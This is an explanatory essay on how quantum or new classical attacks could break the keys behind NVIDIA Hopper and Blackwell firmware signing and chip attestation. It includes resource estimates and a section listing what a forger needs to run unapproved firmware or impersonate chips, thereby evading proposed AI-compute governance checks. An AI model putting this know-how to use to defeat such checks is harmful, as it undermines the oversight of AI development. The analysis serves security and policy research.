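# How quantum computers could forge the firmware signatures and the identities of AI chips

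## The keys in an AI chip and what each one vouches for

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors, many of them NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs). Each chip runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its functions. Before running the firmware, the chip checks a digital signature to confirm that the manufacturer approved it. When asked, recent chips can also identify themselves to outsiders with a signed report of what they are and what firmware they run. This process is called attestation, and the verifier who checks the report may be a customer, a cloud operator or an inspector.

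Firmware signing and chip identity both rest on public-key cryptography, and a large enough quantum computer could break the kinds these chips use. An attacker who recovered the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could run any code on a genuine chip. An attacker who recovered a chip's identity key could impersonate that chip to a verifier. An attacker who recovered the manufacturer's keys for certifying identities could also create a phantom chip, a valid identity for hardware that nobody built. The harm could reach well past the chips' owners, because several proposals for regulating AI would use the chips to enforce the rules or prove compliance.

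### Keys, signatures, hashes, certificates and fuses

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares. Computing the public key from the private key takes a fraction of a second, but no ordinary computer can do the reverse in any practical time. The owner can use the private key to compute a file's signature, a short string of bytes that anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file, but not whether the file is any good.

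Two families of signature matter for AI chips. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve signatures rely on the difficulty of a problem about points on a curve, and they reach similar strength with much shorter keys. ECDSA is the most common elliptic-curve signature scheme, and P-384 is a standard curve built on 384-bit numbers. Shor's algorithm, run on a quantum computer, solves both problems, and the computing resources it needs vary with the family and the length of the key.

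A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. NVIDIA's chips use SHA-384, which produces a 48-byte fingerprint. At start-up, a chip hashes pieces of its firmware and configuration and records the results, which are called measurements.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. The signer, a certificate authority, may hold a certificate from a higher authority, so certificates form chains. A chain ends in a root certificate, which its owner signs with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. No higher authority signs the root certificate, so whoever checks the chain has to trust the root from the start.

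Fuses are tiny elements in the silicon that the manufacturer can set once and never reset. They store a small amount of data, such as a key. Read-only memory (ROM) holds code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. Together they form the root of trust, the part of the chip that every later security check depends on.

### From power-on to running firmware

NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor Blackwell are an example of how these parts fit together. Public documentation of the design is incomplete. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that several of the chip's security engines appear only in diagrams, with their precise roles "largely undocumented". They reconstructed much of the design by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and NVIDIA's driver (the software on the host computer that operates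 the GPU) and comparing what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

Start-up begins in the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor inside the GPU. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust, which starts from ROM as soon as power comes on, independently of the host computer. The ROM code checks the signature on the FSP's firmware. Some boards have an external security controller, which, according to Gu and colleagues, also checks the FSP's firmware.

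The driver waits for the FSP to finish, then sends it a message. The message contains the location in the host's memory of the next piece of firmware, the GSP-FMC, along with a SHA-384 hash, a public key and a signature. (GSP stands for GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. FMC stands for First Mutable Code, the first code on that processor that NVIDIA can replace after manufacture.) The FSP copies the firmware, checks the signature and, if it passes, starts the code. The FMC then copies a larger program, the GSP-RM or resource manager, into GPU memory, checks it and launches it. The resource manager then initialises the chip and allocates its resources.

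The ROM checks the FSP's firmware, the FSP checks the FMC, and the FMC checks the resource manager. Each check depends on the one before it, so code that got past the FSP's check could approve whatever came next.

Sources differ on the role of SEC2, another security processor. According to the kernel documentation, it plays no part in starting Hopper or Blackwell chips this way. Gu and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's driver as showing that, from Blackwell on, SEC2 can also start the GSP by a process much like the FSP's. Both can be true if Blackwell supports two ways of starting the GSP, and in either case what runs depends on a signature from NVIDIA.

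NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that hardware then prevents anyone from altering the loaded firmware until the next reset. It concludes that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". That conclusion assumes that only NVIDIA can produce NVIDIA's signatures. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues take from NVIDIA, the adversary may control the host machine, rewrite the GPU's start-up firmware or physically unplug the card; only denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks on the silicon are out of scope. Against such an adversary, the GPU relies on the signature check to keep unapproved firmware from running.

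The firmware signature authenticates only the code. It does not identify the individual chip, because every chip of a type uses the same signed file. The Linux kernel driver source file *fsp.rs* (2026), for instance, requests the FMC by chip type and version number. The signature also does not show that the code is the newest release, though *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) lists firmware revocation, a means of retiring old versions, among Hopper's security features.

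The public half of this key is easy to find. A Linux driver patch by Hubbard (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, reads the hash, the public key and the signature from the firmware file, which ships with the driver software. Checking the signature against that key alone would not show that the firmware came from NVIDIA, since anyone could supply their own key and a matching signature. The FSP must therefore also hold something that lets it recognise NVIDIA's key. Chips usually store a hash of the genuine public key in ROM or fuses for this purpose. NVIDIA probably does the same, but neither the kernel documentation nor Gu and colleagues describe that step.

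The algorithm takes more working out than it should. The kernel documentation covers Hopper and Blackwell together and gives RSA with a 3,072-bit key, usually written RSA-3072. When kernel developers discussed the matter in June 2026, they too started from RSA-3072, until Hubbard (2026) recalled meeting a shorter length on one generation of chips. The next day Tabi (2026), also of NVIDIA, listed the actual lengths:

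| Chip | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| gh100 (Hopper) | 384 | 384 |
| gb100 (Blackwell, data centre) | 97 | 96 |
| gb10b | 384 | 384 |
| gb202 | 97 | 96 |
| gr100 | 97 | 96 |

The Hopper figures fit RSA-3072 exactly, since 3,072 bits are 384 bytes. The gb100 figures, 97 bytes for the public key and 96 for the signature, do not fit RSA-3072 but match ECDSA on the P-384 curve. A P-384 public key consists of two 48-byte coordinates, commonly preceded by one byte that marks the format, and a signature consists of two 48-byte numbers. Tabi does not name the algorithm in his message, and he put a row of question marks beside the 97, so ECDSA P-384 is a strong inference from the lengths. The same two gb100 figures appear in another developer's driver code that Tabi (2025) had reviewed a year earlier. RSA-3072 is therefore right for the H100 and almost certainly wrong for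 Blackwell's main data-centre chip.

### From a fused key to the manufacturer's root

Attestation uses different keys. Attestation is part of what NVIDIA calls confidential computing, a mode that keeps a customer's data hidden from the machine's operator while the GPU processes it. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer needs evidence that the receiver is a real NVIDIA chip in a known state.

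At manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key unique to each chip, called the device identity key, into the chip's fuses. According to Gu and colleagues, only the SEC2 engine can read it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* makes a stronger claim for Blackwell, that the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, speaking for NVIDIA and Microsoft, described the FSP as the engine that sets up attestation, while NVIDIA's patents name SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't matter for security, because both engines are inside the trusted part of the chip.

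The chip signs its reports with a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with the device identity key. It derives the attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, so a chip that starts with different measured firmware should end up with a different attestation key. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. Gu and colleagues leave open whether the secret is the device identity key itself or a separate value in the fuses.

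Above the chip stands NVIDIA's own hierarchy, and the complete chain has five certificates:

1. The Attestation Certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The device identity key signs it.
2. The Device Identity Certificate contains the public half of the device identity key. NVIDIA's Provisioner authority signs it, and with that signature NVIDIA vouches that the chip is genuine.
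3. The Provisioner Certificate covers the Provisioner authority's own key.
4. The Model Certificate sits between the Provisioner and the root.
5. The Root Certificate belongs to NVIDIA's top authority, which signs it itself.

The verifier gets the first two from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It then replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false root. It checks the signatures up the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

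The verifier then requests the report and checks its signature against the public key in the Attestation Certificate. The report has 64 records, whose contents are mostly hashes of firmware and configuration, along with data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's examples of what the chip measures include the fuses that control debugging and firmware revocation, the firmware loaded from the card and from the driver, and the state of the hardware firewalls. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values, a list signed by NVIDIA of the measurements that approved firmware should produce. Any mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

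Each signature in this chain supports a narrow claim. The Provisioner's signature supports the claim that NVIDIA made the chip, the device identity key's signature ties an attestation key to that chip, and the attestation key's signature ties a set of measurements to the attestation key. The last claim means little without the other two. An attacker with a device identity key could certify an attestation key they made, and one with the Provisioner key could certify a device identity key they made.

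In its announcement of the feature, NVIDIA describes the H100's identity as a "device-unique ECC-384 key pair", meaning a 384-bit elliptic-curve pair. NVIDIA doesn't specify the signature scheme there, but ECDSA on P-384 is the natural reading. The announcement is also imprecise about who signs the identity certificate. According to its wording, the chip's own key pair signs the certificate, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Provisioner authority does.

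NVIDIA's post does not specify the algorithm for the attestation key derived from the fuses. The closest evidence is for the tray of networking switches in a rack of Blackwell chips. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, updated in March 2026, lists SHA-384 with ECDSA P-384 for every component in that tray that produces attestations. The GPU's attestation key very likely uses P-384 too, but this is an extrapolation because the list does not include the GPU.

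The public half of the device identity key is kept in several places. Gu and colleagues read the certificate from the GPU, while Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the driver building it from the public key in a memory chip on the card. NVIDIA's post says the company also keeps the public key, and that customers can get the certificate from its Device Identity Service, which NVIDIA elsewhere defines as a publicly accessible web endpoint. The company's network adapters work similarly. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*, that adapter generates two new certificates containing hashes of its firmware each time it starts, and returns the entire certificate chain in reply to a standard request.

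### The keys side by side

The table has one row for each key in the two chains. "Not stated" marks a point that the sources above leave open.

| Key | Who holds the private half | How many exist | Where the public half is found | Algorithm | Who accepts the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key for the FSP's firmware | NVIDIA | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The chip's ROM code, and the external controller if the board has one |
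| Firmware-signing key for the GSP-FMC | NVIDIA | Not stated; at least two across Hopper and Blackwell, since the lengths differ | In the firmware file, which ships with the driver | RSA-3072 on Hopper; on gb100, lengths that fit ECDSA P-384 | The FSP |
| Firmware-signing key for the GSP-RM | NVIDIA | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The GSP-FMC |
| Attestation key | The chip | One per chip for each set of measured firmware (inferred) | Attestation Certificate, from the chip | Not stated for the GPU; ECDSA P-384 in NVIDIA's switch trays | The verifier, on reports |
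| Device identity key | The chip, in its fuses | One per chip | Device Identity Certificate, from the chip or NVIDIA's web service | 384-bit elliptic curve on the H100; not stated for Blackwell | The verifier, on the Attestation Certificate |
| Provisioner key | NVIDIA | Not stated | Provisioner Certificate, from the driver | Not stated | The verifier, on Device Identity Certificates |
| Model key | NVIDIA | Not stated; the name suggests one per chip model | Model Certificate, from the driver | Not stated | The verifier, on the Provisioner Certificate |
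| Root key | NVIDIA | One at the top of each chain | Root Certificate; the verifier uses its own copy | Not stated | The verifier, by prior trust |

The number of keys of each type matters more than anything else in the table, because an attacker with limited time on a quantum computer would look at it first when choosing which keys to break. Each chip has its own device identity key, so breaking one gives the attacker one chip's identity. There are few firmware-signing keys and few keys in NVIDIA's certificate hierarchy, and each covers a whole population of chips.

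### What regulators would like the chips to do

A governance feature is a function of a chip meant to enforce a rule or to prove compliance with one. Four of them recur in the argument about forged keys:

- A licence check stops a chip from working, or limits it, unless it has a valid signed licence.
- A location check gives a verifier evidence of roughly where a chip is, for instance to show that nobody has smuggled it past export controls.
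- A workload report is a verifiable statement about what a chip has computed, such as the amount of computation in a training run.
- A fleet count is a tally of the distinct chips that a company or a country has, made by counting valid chip identities.

Most of this is still only proposed. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say that licences, location checks and workload reports need further research, and that tamper resistance is one of the main open problems. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use, and those that are ready tend to be outside the chip. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, which gives a rough workload report without cryptography. Software that recognises AI training from power draw and network traffic reached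 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to evade it. Ansari classes metering inside the chip as needing research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years to deploy widely enough to matter.

Hopper and Blackwell chips already check firmware signatures at start-up and support attestation. Counting the chips in a fleet would require little more from an H100 than the unique identity it already has. The missing part is an institution that keeps a registry of the chips known to exist and has the authority to demand attestations from all of them.

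### Signatures the chip checks and signatures the verifier checks

The chip itself accepts or rejects firmware signatures, which is not the case for attestation signatures. It checks the firmware's signature at power-on, using the contents of its ROM and fuses, and runs the code if the signature passes. NVIDIA can issue new firmware, but it cannot rewrite the ROM of a chip already in a customer's rack, so a Hopper chip will keep applying the rule in its ROM for as long as it is in service.

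In attestation, the verifier that decides whether to accept a chip is ordinary software on somebody else's computer. It holds its own root certificate and can query a revocation service. Its owner can update it overnight, or have it check each chip against a registry and reject any that are not listed. A passing signature changes the verifier's behaviour but nothing inside the chip. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes for Blackwell, a successful check leads to the release of secrets such as the decryption keys for an AI model.

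The governance features divide the same way. For a location check, a workload report or a fleet count, someone outside verifies a signature that the chip made, whereas for a licence check the chip verifies a signature that a licensing authority made. In one design that Ansari describes, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each verify an ECDSA signature on the licence against a public key in ROM. This would add another key to the table, controlled by an authority other than the verifier. Many features may never get dedicated circuits. O'Gara and colleagues point out that some could be added through firmware or driver updates alone. A feature implemented in firmware also depends on the firmware-signing key, regardless of who checks its output.

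## What a quantum computer can compute from a public key

Both chains of keys are secure only if nobody can compute a private key from its public key. A large enough quantum computer could do so for both RSA and elliptic-curve keys by running Shor's algorithm, published in 1994.

For an elliptic-curve key, Shor's algorithm computes the private key from the public key and the curve's published parameters. For an RSA key, it factors the public key's modulus into its two secret primes, from which an ordinary computer can calculate the private key almost instantly. The attacker doesn't need a chip, access to the manufacturer's network or sample signatures. The computation runs entirely on the attacker's own machine, so the manufacturer gets no warning.

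The computation yields the owner's private key. Signatures an attacker makes with it pass every check that the owner's signatures pass, so a verifier cannot tell from a signature who made it. Each run attacks a single key.

### Hashes, shared secrets and fuses

Shor's algorithm exploits a repeating pattern in the arithmetic behind RSA and elliptic curves, but hash functions have no such pattern. The best general quantum attack on them is Grover's algorithm, a search method that reduces the number of guesses to its square root. Finding a file to match a given SHA-384 fingerprint would take about 2^192 guesses instead of 2^384, which is still infeasible. Ciphers with a shared secret key, such as AES-256, resist quantum attack for the same reason. The US National Security Agency (NSA) keeps AES-256 and SHA-384 or SHA-512 in CNSA 2.0, its list of quantum-resistant algorithms for national security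 systems, alongside new public-key algorithms (Stern 2026).

This rules out some attacks on an AI chip. If the chip recognises NVIDIA's key by a stored hash, an attacker cannot substitute a key of their own. They also cannot write malicious firmware that produces an approved measurement, because that would require finding a second file with the same SHA-384 hash. The algorithm needs the public key as input, so an attacker cannot use it on a key that outsiders have never seen or have seen only as a hash.

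Shor's algorithm computes a private key from its public key, so it cannot recover a random secret that exists only in a chip's fuses. The device identity key is also in the fuses, but its public half is available outside the chip, and an attacker can compute the private half from that without touching the hardware. The secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys could be either a separate random value, which the attack would not reveal, or the device identity key itself. In the second case, an attacker who broke the identity key would also have the starting material for every attestation key the chip derives.

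### From Q = [k]P to k

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. A fixed rule adds any two points to give a third. The standard for each curve specifies a base point P. The private key is a random whole number k, and the public key is the point Q = [k]P, which is k copies of P added together.

A computer can calculate Q from k in a few hundred additions by repeatedly doubling P, even when k has 384 bits. The best published method for recovering k from Q on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps for a 256-bit curve and 2^192 for P-384.

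Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, sets out the quantum route in four steps:

1. Put two registers, u and v, into a superposition of all their possible values, each as many bits long as the key.
2. Compute the point [u]P + [v]Q into a third register, for all those values at once.
3. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, an operation that brings out repeating patterns, to u and v.
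4. Measure both registers, and calculate k from the result on an ordinary computer.

The pattern comes from the public key, Q = [k]P. The point in the third register equals [u + kv]P, so it stays the same when v rises by one and u falls by k. On a toy curve with 7 points and k = 3, the pairs (5, 0), (2, 1) and (6, 2) all give the point [5]P, and u drops by 3 each time, counting modulo 7. The Fourier transform turns that regular step into a pair of numbers whose ratio is k. On the toy curve, it might return (2, 6), and 6 divided by 2 is 3. On a real curve, one measurement is enough to find k more than half the time.

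Almost all the work is in step 2, which is a series of point additions. Current designs handle 16 bits of u or v at a time by looking up a precomputed point in a table and adding it. For a 256-bit key, that means 32 additions. A table lookup replaces the first and extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three, leaving 28.

### The estimates for 256-bit curves

Researchers describe the size of such a computation by the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates it needs. Logical qubits are error-corrected quantum bits, each built from many physical ones, and their number sets the size of the machine. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. These gates take many resources on an error-corrected machine, so researchers use their number as a proxy for running time.

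Most of the recent work uses secp256k1, the 256-bit curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, a group mostly from Google, gave two versions of the computation in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), one needing at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would finish in minutes, if its operations fail no more than about once in a thousand. That is nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates.

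The group withheld its circuits because it thinks the field should stop publishing improved attacks in detail. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that lets anyone confirm the circuits exist at the stated size without seeing them. By June, Schrottenloher had published his own design, with code, that needs about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer gates for each point addition. This open design makes the group's estimate easier to believe.

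The counts have since fallen again. In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) start from a baseline design by Häner and colleagues with 1,457 qubits and 39.3 million gates, then split the job into many shorter runs.

| Design | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 90 million | 1 |
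| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | at most 1,450 | at most 70 million | 1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | about 1,210 | about 72 million | 1 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | about 1,460 | about 58 million | 1 |
| Häner and colleagues | 1,457 | 39.3 million | 1, with an 86% chance of success |
| Guang and colleagues | 1,246 | 11.9 million | 102 |

(Schrottenloher's totals here come from putting his counts for a single addition into his formula for the whole algorithm.)

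Short runs help because a single uncorrected error can spoil a run, and the chance of one grows with the number of qubits and gates. Measured by qubits and gates together, the largest run in the design by Guang and colleagues is 3.87 times smaller than the baseline, so a less reliable machine could complete it. The design takes more total work, about 1.2 billion gates against 118 million for three attempts at the baseline. Guang and colleagues also proved that, within their limit on total work, splitting alone can shrink the largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. The rest of their gain came from more efficient arithmetic, some of which relies on six symmetries that secp256k1 has and P-384 lacks.

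An attacker short of qubits can use a design by Chevignard and colleagues, which needs fewer qubits but takes 22 runs on average, with about 550 billion Toffoli gates in each.

### Fast machines and slow ones

The same number of gates takes much longer to run on some hardware than on others. Babbush and colleagues distinguish "fast-clock" machines, built from superconducting circuits, silicon or photons, from "slow-clock" machines, built from trapped ions or neutral atoms. If a fast-clock machine runs 70 million Toffoli gates in 15 minutes, each gate takes about 13 microseconds. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion computers, estimates that it would need just under 26 days per key. If that estimate is for a 256-bit key and the same 70 million gates, each gate takes about 32 milliseconds, roughly 2,500 times as long.

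For cryptocurrencies, the gap in speed determines which attacks are possible. A fast machine could break a key in the short time between a payment's announcement and its confirmation, while a slow one could only break keys that had been public for a long time. A Hopper chip's firmware-signing key and device identity key stay the same for its whole service life, so even a machine that takes a month per key could break either one while the chip is in service. A faster machine would let the attacker break more keys in a year.

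### Scaling up to P-384

NVIDIA's device identity keys use a 384-bit curve, and Blackwell's firmware signatures almost certainly do too. The figures in this table are an extrapolation from Schrottenloher's formulas, not a published estimate. They use his version that works for any prime, because the more efficient one relies on the special form of secp256k1's prime.

| Quantity | 256-bit curve | P-384 | How it scales |
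|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | about 1,210 | about 1,780 | 4.355 per key bit, plus a small term that grows with the square root of the key length |
| Point additions | 28 | 44 | twice the key length, divided by 16, minus 4 |
| Toffoli gates for the arithmetic in one addition | 3.6 million | 8.1 million | square of the key length |
| Toffoli gates for table lookups in one addition | 0.2 million | 0.2 million | no change |
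| Toffoli gates in all | 106 million | 365 million | additions multiplied by gates per addition |

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. The key is 1.5 times as long, so each addition takes 1.5² = 2.25 times as many gates, and there are 44/28 = 1.57 times as many additions. Multiplying the two gives about 3.5 times the gates. The lookups, which do not grow, reduce this to 3.4.

The version with fewer gates scales to about 2,200 qubits and 290 million gates. Scaling the design by Häner and colleagues would give roughly 130 million gates, if its arithmetic is equally efficient with P-384's less convenient prime. That condition is doubtful, but the estimate suggests that 365 million is nearer the top of the range than the bottom.

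At 13 microseconds per gate, 130 to 365 million gates take between half an hour and an hour and a quarter. IonQ's 26 days would grow to about three months, so each machine could break about four keys a year. The number of physical qubits is harder to estimate. Scaling half a million by 1.5 gives 750,000, but a longer run also needs stronger error correction, so 750,000 to a million seems reasonable for a superconducting machine.

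P-384 is therefore not much harder for a quantum computer to break than Bitcoin's curve. Its extra 128 bits multiply the number of quantum gates needed by three and a half, whereas they multiply an ordinary computer's work by 2^64.

### RSA-3072 and the order in which the keys fall

Estimates for RSA have also dropped quickly. Schrottenloher recounts that Gidney and Ekerå estimated in 2021 that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take 20 million physical qubits, and that Gidney later lowered the estimate to one million, with a running time of under a week. About half of the reduction in qubits came from better algorithms and the rest from a better physical layout.

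RSA-3072, the firmware-signing scheme on Hopper, has a key 1.5 times as long as RSA-2048's. In the standard method, the number of gates grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so RSA-3072 needs about 3.4 times as many. The number of qubits grows roughly in proportion to the key length. The P-384 and RSA-3072 rows below are extrapolations of this kind and are meaningful to only one significant figure.

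| Key | Physical qubits | Time on a fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| P-384 | 750,000 to 1 million | about an hour |
| RSA-2048 | about 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-3072 | about 1.5 million | about three weeks |

Quantum computers would therefore break an H100's device identity key before its firmware-signing key. The machine needed for the identity key could be smaller, but by less than a factor of two, and another advance in factoring could close that gap. Breaking the identity key would also be several hundred times faster, and that advantage looks much less likely to disappear. An attacker with the first machine able to break P-384 could impersonate an H100 but could not yet sign firmware for it.

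Blackwell probably has no such interval. If its firmware-signing and device identity keys are both on P-384, the same quantum computer would break either in about the same time. The move from RSA-3072 to P-384 made the firmware signature stronger against classical computers, since the best classical attack takes around 2^128 steps on RSA-3072 and 2^192 on P-384, but weaker against quantum computers. Babbush and colleagues explain that elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times smaller than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer can break them.

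The Provisioner, Model and Root keys would fall at the same time as the device identity keys if they are P-384 as well.

### The NSA's advisory of December 2026

All of this assumes that only a quantum computer can break these keys, but that became less certain in December 2026. On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. One reason it gave was that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. It singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust as hard to update once a device is in service, and warned that some equipment might need replacing.

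The NSA did not say which algorithms the discoveries affect. In its accompanying advisory, the agency tells operators to record every system that uses an algorithm outside its approved lists, such as elliptic-curve signatures on any curve other than P-384 or P-521. It also tells them to use at least RSA-3072 or P-384 when they update their root keys. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes both instructions. A footnote in the advisory allows RSA-2048 where old systems need it, but Petersson (2026) points out in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* that there is no matching exception for P-256, the most widely used 256-bit curve.

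In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) added that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The statement does not name an algorithm either.

Everything beyond that is inference. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic libraries of the Go programming language, concludes that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the report came from AI companies and nobody mentioned progress in quantum hardware. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, draws the same conclusion from the list and later wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. He added that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody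 can exploit the weakness in practice.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced. The NSA had already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. The older *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite* does set exactly those minimums for signatures, so the list on its own is weak evidence of a new attack.

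The browser makers' response is stronger evidence. According to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), a Reuters story, Google said on 4 December that Chrome would show a full-page warning for certain sites whose certificates depend on P-256, starting after 15 March. Petersson says the deadline applies only to the keys of certificate authorities. Mozilla is also moving off the curve but has given no date. Its cryptographers say they have not been told what the discovery is, but understand it to be a substantial advance in attacks by ordinary computers. The NSA has long preferred larger curves, but that preference would hardly prompt browser makers to act within days, so a real weakness in 256-bit curves looks likely. However, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that none of this implied a practical break today.

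Such a weakness would not by itself break the chip keys whose algorithms are known. P-384 is a different curve over a different prime, so solving the problem on P-256 does not solve it on P-384. An attack that depends on some peculiarity of P-256 would not work on P-384, and a more general attack would still take more work because P-384 keys are longer. According to a guess in an outside analysis that Petersson cites, the work against 256-bit curves has fallen from 2^128 steps to between 2^64 and 2^85. If the exponent shrank in the same proportion on P-384, the work would be between 2^96 and 2^128 steps, and even the lower figure is four billion times 2^64. RSA-3072 depends on the difficulty of factoring, which is a separate problem.

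The main reason for doubt is a statement by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who has been briefed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. That may be advice to migrate everything rather than a description of the attack, and it fits poorly with the NSA's willingness to accept new P-384 and RSA-3072 roots. If he means it literally, an attacker might not need a quantum computer to forge these signatures. For now the better reading is that P-384 and RSA-3072 have lost some of their safety margin against unexpected attacks, and that any NVIDIA key of undocumented type might turn out to be on a 256-bit curve.

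## Forged firmware signatures and control of a genuine chip

A forged firmware signature makes a chip accept code that its manufacturer never approved. The chip and its identity are both genuine. In *Mapping Quantum Threats*, Benitez (2025) describes the quantum attack as making valid signatures "just from the public key".

This definition excludes other ways of getting unwanted code onto a chip, such as when an owner exploits a bug in firmware the manufacturer signed or goes back to a release that predates a restriction. Neither needs a quantum computer, and the manufacturer can fix both with a new release and a higher minimum version. Someone who steals the firmware-signing key, however, can do everything the quantum attacker can.

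### What a forger needs

1. The public key. For the FMC, the first replaceable code on the GPU System Processor (GSP), it ships with the driver. Storing only a hash of the key in the chip would not keep the key secret, because the chip needs the full key to check a signature.
2. The private key. On a fast quantum computer, computing it would take about three weeks for Hopper's RSA-3072 key and about an hour for a P-384 key.
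3. Firmware worth signing. Most of NVIDIA's firmware is closed and ships only as binaries, so writing a replacement from scratch would be a huge job. Changing one decision in the existing program is a much smaller one, and may be enough to evade a rule.
4. A way to deliver the firmware to the chip. The owner has one, because the driver on the host computer tells the chip where in memory to find the FMC. An outsider would have to break into the host first.
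5. A pass from any other check on the same code, such as a version counter or a second security controller.

A criminal attacking someone else's machine usually finds it hard to get forged firmware onto it. With AI chips, the suspected rule-breaker is often the owner, who has the hardware, the administrator's password and plenty of time.

### How the chip recognises the manufacturer's key

Public documents do not describe how the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) recognises NVIDIA's key. It probably uses a hash stored in fuses. This is an inference from the essay *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled*, which describes that method as the most common way to build secure boot, the start-up check that refuses unsigned code.

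Whether NVIDIA could ever change the FMC key depends on where its hash is stored. According to *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026), the public key may be in either the device's firmware or its root of trust. If the hash is in the FSP's own firmware, NVIDIA could replace the key by releasing new FSP firmware. But the chip also has to check the FSP's firmware, and it does so from ROM. The chain has to start from something fixed in the silicon, so there must be at least one key that no update can change, unless NVIDIA built in a way to switch to another.

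### One key for every chip of a type

Every chip of a type uses the same signed file, so a forged file that runs on one H100 will run on the others, unless their version counters differ. The attacker does the quantum computation once and can then give the signed file to anyone who owns the same kind of chip and can install a driver. One government or company with a capable quantum computer could remove a restriction from an entire generation of chips.

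Withdrawing the key is hard for a different reason. When a website's key leaks, the certificate authority revokes the certificate, and browsers can look that up online. No public description of NVIDIA's start-up process includes such a lookup. The FSP works from its ROM, its fuses and a message from the driver, which the owner controls.

Manufacturers can prepare for this by giving a chip several key hashes and a fuse to retire each one. NVIDIA may have done something similar, since its product brief for one H100 model lists "key revocation" among the functions of the board's external security controller. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes the passage. Revocation would help against a quantum attacker only if the replacement key used an algorithm that a quantum computer cannot break, because the attacker could break another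 RSA-3072 key in three more weeks.

Retiring the old key also requires the owner to install an update, which an owner who plans to use forged firmware will not do. D'Onghia and Lioy note that revoking a key often means installing firmware that contains a new one. The chip accepts that update because of its signature, and once the old key is broken, the attacker can produce equally valid updates.

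### What forged firmware controls

An attacker who can sign the FMC controls the check on the resource manager, the program that sets up the chip, and so can load any version of that program. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP's firmware lets software read and change settings such as confidential-computing mode, memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink, the connection between GPUs. An attacker who could sign FSP firmware would control how the chip handles these settings.

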